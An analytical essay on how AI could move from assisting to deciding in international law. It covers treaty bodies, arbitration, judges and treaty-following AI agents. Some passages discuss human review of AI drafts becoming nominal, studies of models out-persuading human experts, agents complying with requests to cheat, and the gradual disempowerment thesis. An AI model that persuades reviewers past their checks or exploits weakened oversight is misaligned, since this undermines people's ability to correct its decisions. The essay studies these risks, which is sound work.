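Public institutions have mostly started with language work. Translators at the UN routinely use an in-house program called eLUNa, which offers machine translations alongside passages from earlier UN documents. The translators then accept or correct the suggestions. This use is closest to the stage of describing, since the software restates what someone else has written.

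Translation can still matter in a legal dispute. In 1967 the Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war. The French text has "des territoires occupés", which can mean all of the occupied territories, and lawyers have argued over the difference ever since. Human translators produced that discrepancy, but a program that suggests the same phrase to every translator could repeat a similar one across many documents before anyone noticed.

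In mediation, the UN has used AI to find out what people affected by a war want. In June 2020 the office of the UN envoy for Yemen consulted more than 500 Yemenis online about a ceasefire and the peace process. Participants typed answers in their own words, and software from a company called Remesh analysed them quickly enough for the organisers to follow up. The software described opinions without proposing any terms, but the way it grouped them could affect what the envoy learned. If it had merged people who wanted a ceasefire first with people who wanted a political deal first, the envoy could have missed a disagreement that mattered to the talks.

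The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes and similar offences. In 2023 its prosecutor launched a website where witnesses and organisations can submit evidence, and announced that AI would help process it. Searching and sorting files is part of the finding stage. Such an announcement doesn't show how much the investigators rely on the software or what it misses.

Foreign ministries have begun to give their staff chatbots. US State Department employees can use one called StateChat to draft, translate and summarise. In June 2025 Reuters reported on an internal cable describing a plan for StateChat to help choose the officials who sit on the department's promotion panels. As with the AI Arbitrator's choice of a human arbitrator, the software would influence who makes a decision. But these panels deal with careers, not foreign policy, and the cable doesn't show whether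 the department carried out the plan.

None of these four uses involves asking a model which state is right about the law. Private use by individual officials and judges is much harder to trace. The ICJ's Statute requires its judges to deliberate in secret, and they normally exchange written notes on a case before deciding it. If a judge asked a chatbot to weigh effective control against overall control for such a note, the published judgment would not mention it. A legal adviser's memo to a minister is usually confidential too. The public record is therefore more reliable on which uses institutions have approved than on how individuals within them use AI.

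| Use | Highest stage | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| AI Arbitrator | Recommending, close to deciding under review | Open since November 2025, with no award by March 2026 |
| Resolution Simulator | Recommending | Launched in March 2026, not binding |
| Quebec arbitration | Disputed: anything from finding to deciding | Court annulled the award in April 2026 |
| UN translation software | Describing | Routine use |
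| Yemen consultation | Describing | Took place in June 2020 |
| International Criminal Court's evidence website | Finding | Launched in 2023, extent of AI use unclear |
| StateChat | Describing and drafting | In use; role in choosing promotion panels planned in 2025 |

### From a leaking roof to a sea border

Every use in the table that went beyond description was in a domestic dispute, and the AI Arbitrator's cases involve companies, so these uses are weak evidence of what would happen between states.

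One reason is the difference in training material. Construction disputes resemble each other, and the AAA had more than 1,500 awards from which a model could learn how arbitrators treat late payments and faulty work. The ICJ has had only about 200 cases since the 1940s, on subjects as different as whaling, genocide and the immunity of foreign ministers. Even a model that predicts construction awards well may have far too few examples to predict rulings on sea borders.

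Speed and low cost, the AI Arbitrator's main selling points, also matter less to a government in a territorial dispute than to a private claimant. A roofer with an $80,000 claim may accept some risk of error to get paid in six weeks, because an ordinary arbitration could use up much of the money. A government arguing over an island has less reason to hurry, and its voters may care more about the island than about the legal fees.

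Mistakes are also harder to correct at the ICJ. The care home in Montreal could ask a court to annul the award, and that court could examine the citations, but no court stands above the ICJ. A state can ask the ICJ to revise its own judgment only if an important new fact comes to light. A construction award also affects few people beyond the two companies, whereas an ICJ ruling on when a state is responsible for an armed group's actions will guide governments that had no part in the case.

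Arbitration between states and foreign investors is closer to what the AI Arbitrator does. The claims are usually for money, the files are mostly documents, and many earlier awards are public. A losing party can often ask a court or a special committee to annul the award. If AI-drafted awards spread to disputes involving governments, they will probably reach investor-state arbitration before the ICJ.

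The AAA has not gone that far. At launch it left cases with cross-border elements to a later phase, so the system's first version could not take even a dispute between a Canadian supplier and an American builder. Unlike the roofer, the winner of such a case might need a court in another country to enforce the award, and the Mondaq article on the AI Arbitrator warns that the loser could argue there that no human arbitrator had really made it.

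## By what steps could assistance turn into authority?

Companies that use the AI Arbitrator agree to its role before it starts work. Most of the steps from assistance to authority would not require such an agreement, because officials can give a model a little more of each task every year without anyone deciding that they should.

Suppose a committee of human rights experts hears complaints against governments. Its staff read each complaint and the government's reply, summarise them, and draft a decision that the members discuss and adopt. The table shows how a model could take over this work one stage at a time.

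| Move | What changes | Main pressure | Legal act needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding to describing | Staff read the model's summary instead of the file | Backlog, budget cuts | No |
| Describing to weighing | The model rates how strong each side's arguments are | Governments send longer submissions, faster, because they use AI too | No |
| Weighing to recommending | The model drafts the decision and staff edit it | A draft costs almost nothing | No |
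| Recommending to deciding under review | The draft stands unless a member objects | Lost skills, fear of blame | Normally a change to the committee's rules |
| Deciding under review to deciding finally | Nobody examines the draft | Review takes time and seems to find little | Yes, on paper |

The members could also make the last two moves out of habit. If they stop reading the drafts before they sign them, the model makes the final decision, whatever the rules require.

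### Backlog and budgets

Backlog is the pressure with the best evidence. Pakistan's courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, and the country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built JudgeGPT, an assistant based on Pakistani statutes and case law, and randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group got the assistant with training in using it, another got the assistant with only a general course on technology and law, and the third got the general course alone.

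Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%. Appeals fell slightly, so the judges' decisions don't seem to have got worse, although appeals are a rough measure of quality. The courts saved an estimated $38.50 or so for every dollar they spent on the tool. A budget committee that sees that estimate will ask why other courts don't have the tool.

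The judges mostly used JudgeGPT for legal research and help with writing. Those who had the specific training used it about four times as much as those who had only the general course. But they moved from open legal questions, where errors are harder to check, towards summaries and text improvement. So heavier use doesn't automatically mean a higher stage of delegation.

People also start using these tools before anyone authorises them. *AI and the public administration* (IGAS, 2026), a report by French government inspectorates, cites a finding that 40% of local authority staff use AI tools without permission. *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that over 60% of surveyed US federal judges had used AI at least once in their judicial work. Only 22.4% used it weekly or daily, and over a third had never used any of the tools in the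 survey.

### The other side's AI and the cheap first draft

An official who distrusts AI may still need it to keep up with a counterpart who uses it. In a trade negotiation, for example, one delegation might use AI to return every morning with forty changes to the text, each with a list of earlier treaties where the other side accepted similar wording. If the other delegation has four lawyers and one night to respond, it will probably ask a model which changes matter. The model would then be judging the changes as well as describing them.

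The same could happen to the human rights committee if governments began to answer each complaint with 300 pages instead of 30. This forecast assumes that the side with less time cannot refuse to read the extra pages. But a committee can set a page limit, while two states in a negotiation would have to agree on one.

An AI system that drafts decisions tends to end up recommending them. Writing a decision from scratch takes days, while editing one takes an hour, so staff with a backlog will start from the model's text. They will then look for problems in the draft instead of working out for themselves what the committee should decide.

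When the law allows more than one result, a reviewer who only checks a draft for mistakes leaves the choice of result to the model. For example, a draft could apply either the effective control test or the overall control test without error, and the reviewer would approve either one. Better models don't solve this problem and may make it worse, because a draft without obvious faults gives the reviewer fewer reasons to reconsider the choice.

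### Skill and blame

People who stop doing a task may lose the ability to do it or to check it. *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems?* (2026) argues that habitually delegating routine work would erode lawyers' core skill of legal reasoning. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a longer chain, proposed by the researcher Subramanyam Sahoo in 2026, in which institutions delegate more because people are less efficient than AI, human capacity then shrinks, and resistance becomes increasingly hard.

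Both are arguments, and the one experiment that comes close to testing them had a more encouraging result. About 100 law students at the University of Minnesota used Gemini 2.5 Pro to work on legal problems. Those who used it from the start did better later, even after the researchers took it away, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association podcast interview with one of the researchers. But the comparison group also used AI, though only to edit their work at the end, as the blog Midwest Frontier AI points out. The trial shows more about when to use AI than about whether to use it, and a short study of students can't show how ten years of reliance affects a legal adviser.

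An institution can also lose a skill without any individual losing it. If a foreign ministry stops hiring junior lawyers because a model does their research, it still has its experienced lawyers at first, but in fifteen years they will be retiring and nobody below them will have built an argument from the sources. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly predict that firms and workers will stop investing in human abilities they expect AI to replace.

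Fear of blame could eventually push officials towards using the model, but for now it mostly discourages them. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot made up, and a database of such incidents had more than 2,293 entries when *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on reliance on legal AI, was written. Two federal judges, one in Mississippi and one in New Jersey, had to withdraw rulings that contained invented quotations and other errors, though the R Street Institute's *Due Processing* notes that judges, unlike lawyers, face few formal consequences for this. An official who reads about these cases will be careful about admitting that a model wrote anything.

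Members' incentives would change once a model had a good record. Suppose later reviews overturn 3% of the committee's decisions based on the model's drafts and 8% of the decisions members wrote themselves. A member who wrongly rejects a draft then has to explain why they thought they knew better, while one who approves a bad draft can answer that everybody relied on the system. A member who is 60% sure that a draft is wrong may therefore find it safer for their career to sign it, even though that is probably the wrong decision.

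### How review becomes nominal

Human review can shrink to a formality while every rule about it stays in force. Some illustrative arithmetic shows how. The committee gets 1,000 drafts from its model in a year, and a careful human would reject 100 of them. Reviewers re-examine a share *c* of the drafts and otherwise just sign. Among the bad drafts they do re-examine, they catch a share *d*. The number of bad drafts that survive is then

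100 × (1 − *cd*)

| Review | *c* | *d* | Bad drafts caught | Bad drafts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0.9 | 90 | 10 |
| Hurried | 0.5 | 0.7 | 35 | 65 |
| Nominal | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 | 90 |

If reviewers never reject a good draft, the careful committee approves 910 drafts and the nominal one approves 990. Anyone who saw only the approval rates would think the nominal committee had the better model.

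The formula assumes that bad drafts are as likely as good ones to get a second look. Reviewers who could tell which drafts were risky would do better. If half of the bad drafts were among the fifth that they re-examined, they would catch 25 instead of 10, but still miss 75. The model's own confidence may not help them choose. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested chatbots on Indian contract law and counted wrong verdicts given with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. This high-confidence error rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. A reviewer who checked only the uncertain answers would have missed these errors, many of which came from applying rules that the legislature had since amended.

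Time limits *c* and *d* together. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each request for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant never responds. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), research assistants took 14 minutes on average to check such cases against written guidelines.

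Suppose the committee has the same four minutes per draft, or about 67 hours for all 1,000. It could read 286 drafts for 14 minutes each and catch 90% of the bad ones among them, which would leave 74 of the 100 bad drafts. Skimming every draft for four minutes would be better only if it caught more than 26% of the bad ones. Reading every draft for 14 minutes would leave only ten bad drafts, but it would take about 233 hours. A limited time budget can therefore make review nominal even when the reviewers are as diligent as before.

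A better model hides the problem with nominal review. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts are bad, nominal review lets 9 through, one fewer than careful review of the worse model did. A manager could reasonably conclude that the careful review was a waste of money. But the committee has lost the ability to notice if the model changes, and the error count doesn't show this. If next year's version makes 100 mistakes again, or makes all its mistakes against one group of complainants, a fifth of the drafts will get a second look from people used to finding nothing.

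Institutions will still have a reason to keep humans signing decisions. People regard decisions by machines as less fair than those by human judges, according to the abstract in HKU Law's *Benjamin Chen et al on Mitigating the Judicial Human–AI Fairness Gap* (2026). Institutions are therefore more likely to let human review decline quietly than to abolish it openly.

### How well do reviewers catch errors?

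Real values of *c* and *d* are hard to find, but some come from Los Angeles. Worledge and colleagues took a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment in debt cases. Six had defects that should have ruled out a judgment, such as a debt that was too old to sue over. The court rejected none of the 92 on these grounds. The court had no AI recommendation to defer to, so workload alone can make review nominal.

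The team then built an assistant on GPT-4.1 to check each legal requirement, recommend an answer and link it to the relevant passage in the file. In a trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often on the average requirement than those without it, and worked 26% faster. They showed some automation bias, accepting a few wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. But they caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and on most requirements they did better than the assistant alone.

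That is encouraging, but the conditions were good. The students had 80 minutes of training, a checklist, and up to ten minutes per case. Most of the questions also had answers they could look up, such as the date of the last payment. The question that required the most reasoning was whether the paperwork showed an unbroken chain of owners for the debt. The students missed half of the defects in that chain with or without the assistant, although there were only six to find. Deciding whether a government had overall control of a militia is much more like checking the chain of owners than looking up a payment date.

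Older research on judges and algorithms suggests the same thing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of that research, reports that algorithmic advice had modest effects in laboratory studies. In one study, judges followed a risk assessment tool 70% of the time, but in several others, judges often overrode the advice. The 70% figure is weak evidence of deference, because the judges might have reached many of the same decisions without the tool.

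The evidence so far suggests that judges do not simply sign whatever the machine produces. But the Los Angeles experiment lasted only four hours, and none of these trials tested the situation in which automation bias should be worst, when a reviewer is in their fifth year with a system that is wrong once in 500 drafts.

Officials can also influence the advice without meaning to. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026), an article for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, reports that some guidance tells civil servants to add context to their prompts, such as which minister they are briefing. In AlgorithmWatch's tests, changing the minister's name sometimes reversed the policy that the chatbot presented as "based on the best available evidence". A reviewer might find no errors in such an answer.

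### Can a model talk a reviewer round?

Reviewers will increasingly be able to question a model about its draft, and its answers may change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models with skilled human persuaders. In four experiments, members of the public had text conversations with a model or a human who tried to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000.

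The models moved people 4.6 points further on a 100-point agreement scale than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with a model raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, while a conversation with a canvasser raised them by about 7 pence.

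The models seem to have won by writing more. They sent replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while the debaters needed a minute and a half for 54 words. When the team limited a model to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, whether or not the claims were true, and people could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

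Legal advisers may be harder to persuade than online volunteers because they have the file, know the subject, and are employed to check claims. The models' lead over human persuaders was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The effect faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but this helps less in an office than in an election campaign, because an official may sign a document within an hour of being convinced. If volume is what persuades, a strict word limit on the model's answers could be an easy protection, though nobody has tried it on reviewers.

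### From summary to law and back

In most fields, an error that people repeat remains an error. Custom is different because a government's stated legal view is evidence of it, even if a model wrote the text. A model's summary could therefore help to make itself true:

1. A legal adviser asks a model about state responsibility for armed groups. It answers that effective control is the dominant test.
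2. The ministry needs a paragraph on this for a written statement to the ICJ and adapts the model's text.
3. The statement becomes public, and it is now evidence of what that state believes.
4. A court or a scholar counts the statements and finds that support for effective control has grown.
5. Developers train the next models on the statements, the judgment and the articles about it.

The next model then has better grounds for calling the test dominant than the last one had.

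An invented example illustrates how quickly the balance could shift. Of 100 published statements, 60 support effective control and 40 support a looser standard. Twenty more appear each year, and without AI they would split 12 to 8. If officials use a model that favours the majority view, they split 16 to 4. After five years, 140 of the 200 statements support effective control, which is 70% instead of 60%. No government has tried to manipulate the outcome, and each can truthfully say that its statement is its own.

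Some links in this loop already exist. The 2,293 incidents show that unchecked AI text reaches courts, and they include only cases where someone noticed a fabrication. Mehmood and colleagues found more AI-generated text in the opinions of judges who had JudgeGPT. Kulveit and colleagues give an example of published text shaping later models. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an erratic personality called Sydney. Users and newspapers wrote about it, the reports became training data, and models from other companies later adopted the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This example concerns chatbot behaviour rather than law, and no comparable evidence shows governments adopting a model's summary as their official position.

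Self-interest would break the loop on many questions. A government that arms militias will not adopt a legal test that makes it responsible for their actions just because a chatbot called the test dominant. In a contested case, the opposing lawyers would also attack that claim. The loop is more likely to work on questions where most governments have no strong view and only want their paragraph to be conventional, such as how the law treats a new kind of data cable.

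### The gradual disempowerment thesis

These moves resemble what Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment. They argue that people across whole societies could lose their influence as AI replaces human work in many small steps, even if no system ever escapes control. Most other scenarios of an AI catastrophe involve a sudden event of that kind.

The argument starts with why governments, markets and cultures serve people. One reason is that people steer them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to a second reason, which is that governments need workers who pay taxes, soldiers who obey orders and officials who carry out the law. Treating all of them badly would put a state at risk. The paper's example is states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less responsive to those citizens.

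AI could remove governments' need for their citizens' taxes and labour. Taxes would come from AI companies, machines would do much of the work of the police and the army, and models would draft statutes, interpret them and perhaps decide cases. Governments would have reasons to allow this, since they compete with other states, AI administration is cheap, and software doesn't take bribes or build its own power base.

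In the milder outcome, which the team calls relative disempowerment, elections continue and politicians keep their offices, but they turn to AI systems to learn what to legislate, how to write it and "what the law even is". In the worst outcome, states stop needing people for anything and treat them as an obstacle, which the team thinks could end in human extinction. Changes in different parts of society would also reinforce each other. For example, companies that profit from AI would lobby against limits on it, and their growing wealth would make that lobbying more effective.

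The paper is about economies, cultures and states and doesn't specifically discuss international courts or treaty bodies, but part of its argument applies to them. When a legal order depends on people, some of those people can refuse. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, resigned in March 2003 because she did not accept that invading Iraq was lawful. Her resignation didn't stop the invasion, but it became part of the public argument over it. A model might warn a minister just as clearly, but it can't resign, and the minister can reword the question or ask another model. As a ministry replaces its lawyers with models, fewer people remain who could object in public.

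The part about taxes and armies applies poorly to the UN, which has neither. Its members fund it and could stop paying for an automated secretariat that displeased them. International institutions would therefore still depend on governments even if they no longer needed human staff. That protects ordinary people only as long as their own governments depend on them, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this dependence will last.

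### What the critics say

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' thesis treats technology as the main actor and people as bystanders. He argues that the many feedback effects they describe all make matters worse, while in real societies people also organise, protest, pass laws and fight over new technology, which can slow or reverse a trend. He expects AI to cause serious social conflict long before people lose control without a struggle.

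Recent events in the courts support him. A Quebec court annulled the care home award, and the province's courts later restricted their judges' use of AI. In January 2026 the California Senate passed a bill to bar judges from delegating decisions to AI, according to the R Street Institute.

Kulveit and colleagues believe people can still intervene, and they propose limits on AI, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions. But they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value people give up by keeping a limit, the more reason they have to get around it, and countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't.

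Which side is right about law may depend on what provokes the resistance. So far it has mainly been embarrassing mistakes, especially invented cases. As models make fewer mistakes, there will be less cause for outrage, while reliance will probably grow. Jedlička's counter-pressure will therefore fade when it is most needed if judges and legislators object only to errors, but it could last if they object to delegation itself, as in the case of the Quebec judge and the Californian bill.

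*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises a different problem. Claiming that AI will pull institutions away from human interests requires knowing how well they serve those interests now, and Kulveit and colleagues may assume too much about this. They partly anticipate the objection in a footnote, where they say they do not claim that institutions satisfy people's preferences completely. They also argue that where a system already rewards harmful results, AI would pursue those results more effectively.

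The criticism has more force in international law than in a functioning democracy. Any one of five states can veto a Security Council resolution, and a rich government can send forty lawyers to a negotiation where a poor one sends two. A model that gave those two lawyers a decent analysis of every clause might bring the outcome closer to what people want, even if it also made the lawyers dependent on the model.

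*Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by one of the paper's authors, summarizes the thesis that institutions serve people mostly because people are useful to them, and so will serve people less when human thinking stops being useful. Someone who believes that human judgment will stay useful in international law, because states want a person to hold responsible or because some questions need one, can accept the reasoning and still reject the forecast.

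### Would governments stop in time?

Governments guard their sovereignty, which is probably the best reason to doubt that delegation would reach the last stage. Most have not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction in advance, and states that hesitate to let fifteen human judges decide their disputes seem unlikely to let a model do it. This is convincing as a prediction about formal delegation, at least in disputes over territory or war.

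A government's wish to protect its sovereignty is a much weaker check on informal reliance on AI than on formal delegation, because informal reliance doesn't require the government to give anything up. The British monarch must still assent to every act of Parliament, and so keeps the formal power to refuse, but last used it in 1708. A minister who always adopts an AI model's legal advice would likewise keep the right to reject it, and so would see no loss of sovereignty to resist.

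Sovereignty is also mostly about independence from other states. A government that doesn't want to rely on an American or Chinese model may pay for its own. This keeps foreign companies out of its legal advice, but it doesn't keep the government's own officials in charge of that advice. They may check a national model less because they trust it more.

Officials also read more carefully when the stakes are higher. A foreign minister will read every line of a memo on a sea border, but hardly anyone above the desk officer reads a routine report to a treaty body or a comment on draft guidelines for fisheries inspections. These texts are numerous and dull, so they are well suited to a model, but they are also part of the record that lawyers later use to prove what states do and believe. A small state with three lawyers in its foreign ministry has more of this work than they can read, and it may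 have no realistic alternative to using a model.

A better argument for the sceptics is that a government can reword its question when it dislikes a model's answer, and advice that changes with the wording has little authority. Two states in a dispute would each present a model's opinion in their own favour, much as they now present a professor's, and neither would feel bound by the other's.

Two states could use a model's answer to settle a dispute only if they agreed in advance on the model, the question and the evidence, and promised to accept the result. Habit can't produce that agreement. Inside a single ministry or secretariat, no opposing party insists on a different answer, so habit could lead staff to let a model decide routine matters subject to their review. Where that review is nominal, the model would in effect be deciding alone.

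## Does international law let an AI hold these roles, and could a treaty change that?

The drafters of the relevant treaties never considered that two governments might want an AI model to settle their dispute. Most of these texts date from between 1945 and 1969. They describe the people who may hold each role, but contain almost nothing about who writes the documents those people sign.

| Role | Text | Who may hold the role | Limits on AI drafting |
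|---|---|---|---|
| Judge at the ICJ | ICJ Statute (1945) | People fit for high judicial office, or recognised experts in international law | None |
| Representative who commits a state to a treaty | Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) | A person with written authority, or holders of certain offices | None |
| Member of the UN Human Rights Committee | International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) | Nationals of the states that have joined | None |
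| Arbitrator between an investor and a state | ICSID Convention (1965) | People who can exercise independent judgment | None |
| Arbitrator in most other cross-border cases | New York Convention (1958) | Anyone the parties and the relevant national law allow | None directly |
| Judge or arbitrator in the European Union | EU AI Act (2024) | Left to other laws | Duties for suppliers and users of some tools |

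None of these texts sets qualifications for a government's legal advisers or for mediators, so a ministry could give a model all of an adviser's work, and two states could accept a model's ceasefire proposal, without amending the texts.

### Judges

The Statute of the International Court of Justice describes judges in terms that fit only human beings. They must be "persons of high moral character" and promise in open court to use their powers "impartially and conscientiously". No two may be nationals of the same state, and they serve nine-year terms during which they may not take other professional work. A model has no nationality, and its developer would probably replace it long before the nine years ended. A popular model would also be doing other work for thousands of people at the same time, perhaps including the lawyers on both sides.

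Lawyers sometimes count companies as persons too, but that wouldn't help an AI candidate. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on building AI systems that follow the law, notes that such systems do not currently have legal rights and duties of their own.

The Statute leaves more room for an AI in a supporting role. The Court may ask "any individual, body, bureau, commission, or other organization" for an expert opinion, which covers a university that runs a model, though not the model itself. The judges could ask the university to have the model read every government statement on armed groups and report how many support the effective control test. The parties could then question the university's experts at the hearing, a chance they don't have when a judge privately asks a chatbot the same question.

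The Statute doesn't regulate private use of this kind, and the secrecy of the judges' deliberations would hide it. A judge who signed a model's text without reading it would arguably break the promise to act conscientiously. But only the other judges can dismiss a colleague, and they would have to discover what happened and then agree unanimously.

States could amend the Statute to admit an AI judge, but two-thirds of UN members (129 of 193), including all five permanent members of the Security Council, would have to ratify the amendment. Two states that want an AI to decide their disputes can sign a separate treaty instead.

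### State representatives

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a person who commits a state to such a treaty must normally produce "full powers", a document from the state's authorities that names that person as its representative. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers don't need the document, and the parties can waive it for others.

Hutchinson, a law lecturer whose 1996 article analyses this rule, writes that states can act only through human beings. His history of the drafting suggests that the drafters wanted each side to know whether the other's representative could commit their state, and weren't regulating who had written that representative's proposals. Early versions read like advice to officials, and even covered whether a telegram could replace papers that were late. A later draft covered when one government could safely rely on what the other's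 representative did.

If an AI system negotiating for a state sent "we accept" to another government, the state would not be bound, because under the convention an unauthorised act has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. But a foreign minister can confirm it with a signature, and the treaty would then be as valid as one negotiated by diplomats, even if two models had negotiated it overnight.

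A national law against AI negotiators would probably not invalidate that treaty. A state can use its own law to escape a treaty only if its consent violated a fundamental rule of that law on who may conclude treaties, and the violation was obvious to the other side.

### Arbitrators

ICSID, a World Bank institution, administers many of the cases that foreign investors bring against states. Its convention requires arbitrators to be people of high moral character who can be relied on to exercise independent judgment. They must give reasons for their award, and those who voted for it must sign it. If an AI served as an arbitrator, the losing party could ask a committee to annul the award on the ground that the tribunal was not properly constituted.

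The convention does not regulate who writes the first draft, and an award can be hard to challenge over its drafting. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague, working under different arbitration rules, ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia argued that the tribunal's assistant had written much of the text. The Hague Court of Appeal held in 2020 that this was no reason to set the awards aside, since the arbitrators had taken responsibility for them. The assistant was a human lawyer, so the ruling doesn't settle what a court would do if an AI model had drafted the text.

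For most other international awards, the winner relies on the New York Convention, under which courts in more than 170 countries enforce awards made abroad. A court may refuse enforcement on a short list of grounds, none of which mentions AI. One is that the tribunal or its procedure was not what the parties had agreed.

Suppose two companies agree in their contract that an AI alone will decide any dispute. The loser would have little basis for objecting to the tribunal's composition, because the companies got the tribunal they chose. The loser could still argue that a machine's output is not an arbitral award, or that enforcing it would violate the public policy of the country where the winner is trying to collect. National judges would decide both points, and they might disagree. Dutch law, for example, allows only natural persons to serve as arbitrators. An AI's award could therefore be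 enforceable in one country but not in another, which gives arbitration institutions a good reason to have a human sign it.

The same ground counts against an award if the parties chose a human who then let a model decide. The Quebec court that annulled the care home award reasoned similarly under domestic law.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the only text in the table written with AI in mind. It classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to help judges research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Similar tools for arbitration and other alternatives to court are also high-risk. Suppliers must manage the risks of these systems, document the systems and design them so that people can oversee them. Under the Act, those people should also be made aware of automation bias. Tools for purely administrative work or narrow preparatory tasks can fall outside the high-risk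 category.

None of this forbids using a model to draft a judgment. The Act's preamble says final decisions "must remain a human-driven activity", but a preamble guides interpretation and does not create a ban by itself.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has moved them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, with the earlier date covering tools for courts. The Act will also have less effect on informal use, because the high-risk category depends largely on what a supplier intends a system for. A company that sells a general chatbot for writing and research may not have intended it for judges, even if a judge uses it to decide a case. The ICJ is in an EU country, the Netherlands, but its immunities there would make it hard for Dutch regulators to inspect its judges'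 laptops.

### Could a model's text become a source of law?

Article 38 of the ICJ Statute lists what the Court applies, starting with treaties, custom and general principles of law. It also lists court decisions and the work of "the most highly qualified publicists" (scholars of public law) from different nations as aids to finding the rules. An AI model does not fit the description of a publicist because it belongs to no nation and has no professional standing.

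A judge can use a good analysis written by an AI without citing it. Scholarship is only an aid, so the judge can check the analysis against the treaties and government statements it relies on and cite those. But the exclusion is easy to get around. A professor can publish a model's analysis under their own name, and if ten professors in ten countries do so, a court that counts scholars will mistake their work for ten independent opinions.

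The more important route is through governments, since a model's memo becomes evidence of opinio juris once a ministry adopts it. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, considers whether the conduct of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could also count as state practice. For example, a coastguard's agent might steer patrol boats around a disputed zone 5,000 times a year. Those acts could count if they are legally the state's.

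Opinio juris would be harder to establish, because the state itself must believe that the law requires the detours. The agent might write "the law requires this detour" in its working notes, but perhaps no official has seen them. A court could reasonably infer the state's belief if other governments publicly pointed out the pattern and the coastguard carried on. Without something like that, the 5,000 detours show how the software behaves but are very weak evidence of what the government thinks.

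### A treaty that AI agents must obey

*Treaty-Following AI* mainly proposes deliberate delegation. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's instructions unless doing so would break a specific treaty designated for it by states.

The proposal responds to a problem of trust. An agent that is loyal to its government but indifferent to the law might break a treaty without being ordered to, whenever that seemed useful. Other states couldn't tell whether anyone had ordered the breach, so they would have less reason to believe the government's promises. Agents are also less likely than human officials to refuse such an order. The article cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

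States would begin by negotiating the guiding treaty. It could be far longer than a normal one, because an agent can consult hundreds of pages before each action. The parties might write separate rules for individual military bases or undersea cables, and agree in advance how to close likely loopholes. They could also use a text that isn't legally binding, such as a joint statement, as the guide. The agents would still treat it as law, so a government could tie its agents to rules that its parliament had never approved.

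Each state would then train or configure its agents to check their plans against the text. The article suggests using reasoning models, but its proposal is meant for more capable agents than today's, which it calls too unreliable for the job. Some evidence suggests that models can produce the necessary legal arguments. Researchers anonymously entered AI-written submissions in the 2025 Jessup moot court, an international law competition for students. The submissions got average to superior scores, including a few that were nearly perfect, though the judges found them well organised but weaker in legal analysis.

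### A disputed term and forty seconds to act

Suppose states A and B agree that their agents will not attack each other's "critical infrastructure". An agent that guards A's government networks detects someone copying army personnel files to a rented server in B. It can disable the server remotely, but the copying will finish in forty seconds. The server also runs a hospital's appointment system. B has always said that critical infrastructure includes every computer a hospital uses, while A says it covers only equipment needed to treat patients. No court has ruled on the question.

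The article describes a decision process that would run roughly like this:

1. *Spot the issue.* The agent notes that disabling the server might break the treaty.
2. *Compare the readings.* It tests both readings under the Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation.
3. *Search further.* It looks for later agreements between A and B, their practice under the treaty and rulings by any tribunal the treaty has set up. Nothing it finds settles the point.
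4. *Estimate the risk.* It puts the chance that disabling the server would be a breach at, say, 30%.
5. *Act or refuse.* It compares this with the legal risk that the treaty allows. If the limit is 10%, it leaves the server running. If the limit is 40%, it disables it.

If the agent refuses, it applies B's reading and A loses the files. If it acts, it applies A's reading and the hospital loses its appointments. Either way, it has done so before any court could rule.

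*Treaty-Following AI* describes the agent's interpretation as an internal check that binds nobody else. That is legally correct, because B can still bring a claim and a tribunal can decide that the agent misread the treaty. But the tribunal might take two years to rule, and the agent would meanwhile apply its reading to every similar case. According to the article, an agent would make tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions a year. A tribunal would review only a handful of them, so in almost all cases the agent's decision would be final, which is the last stage of delegation.

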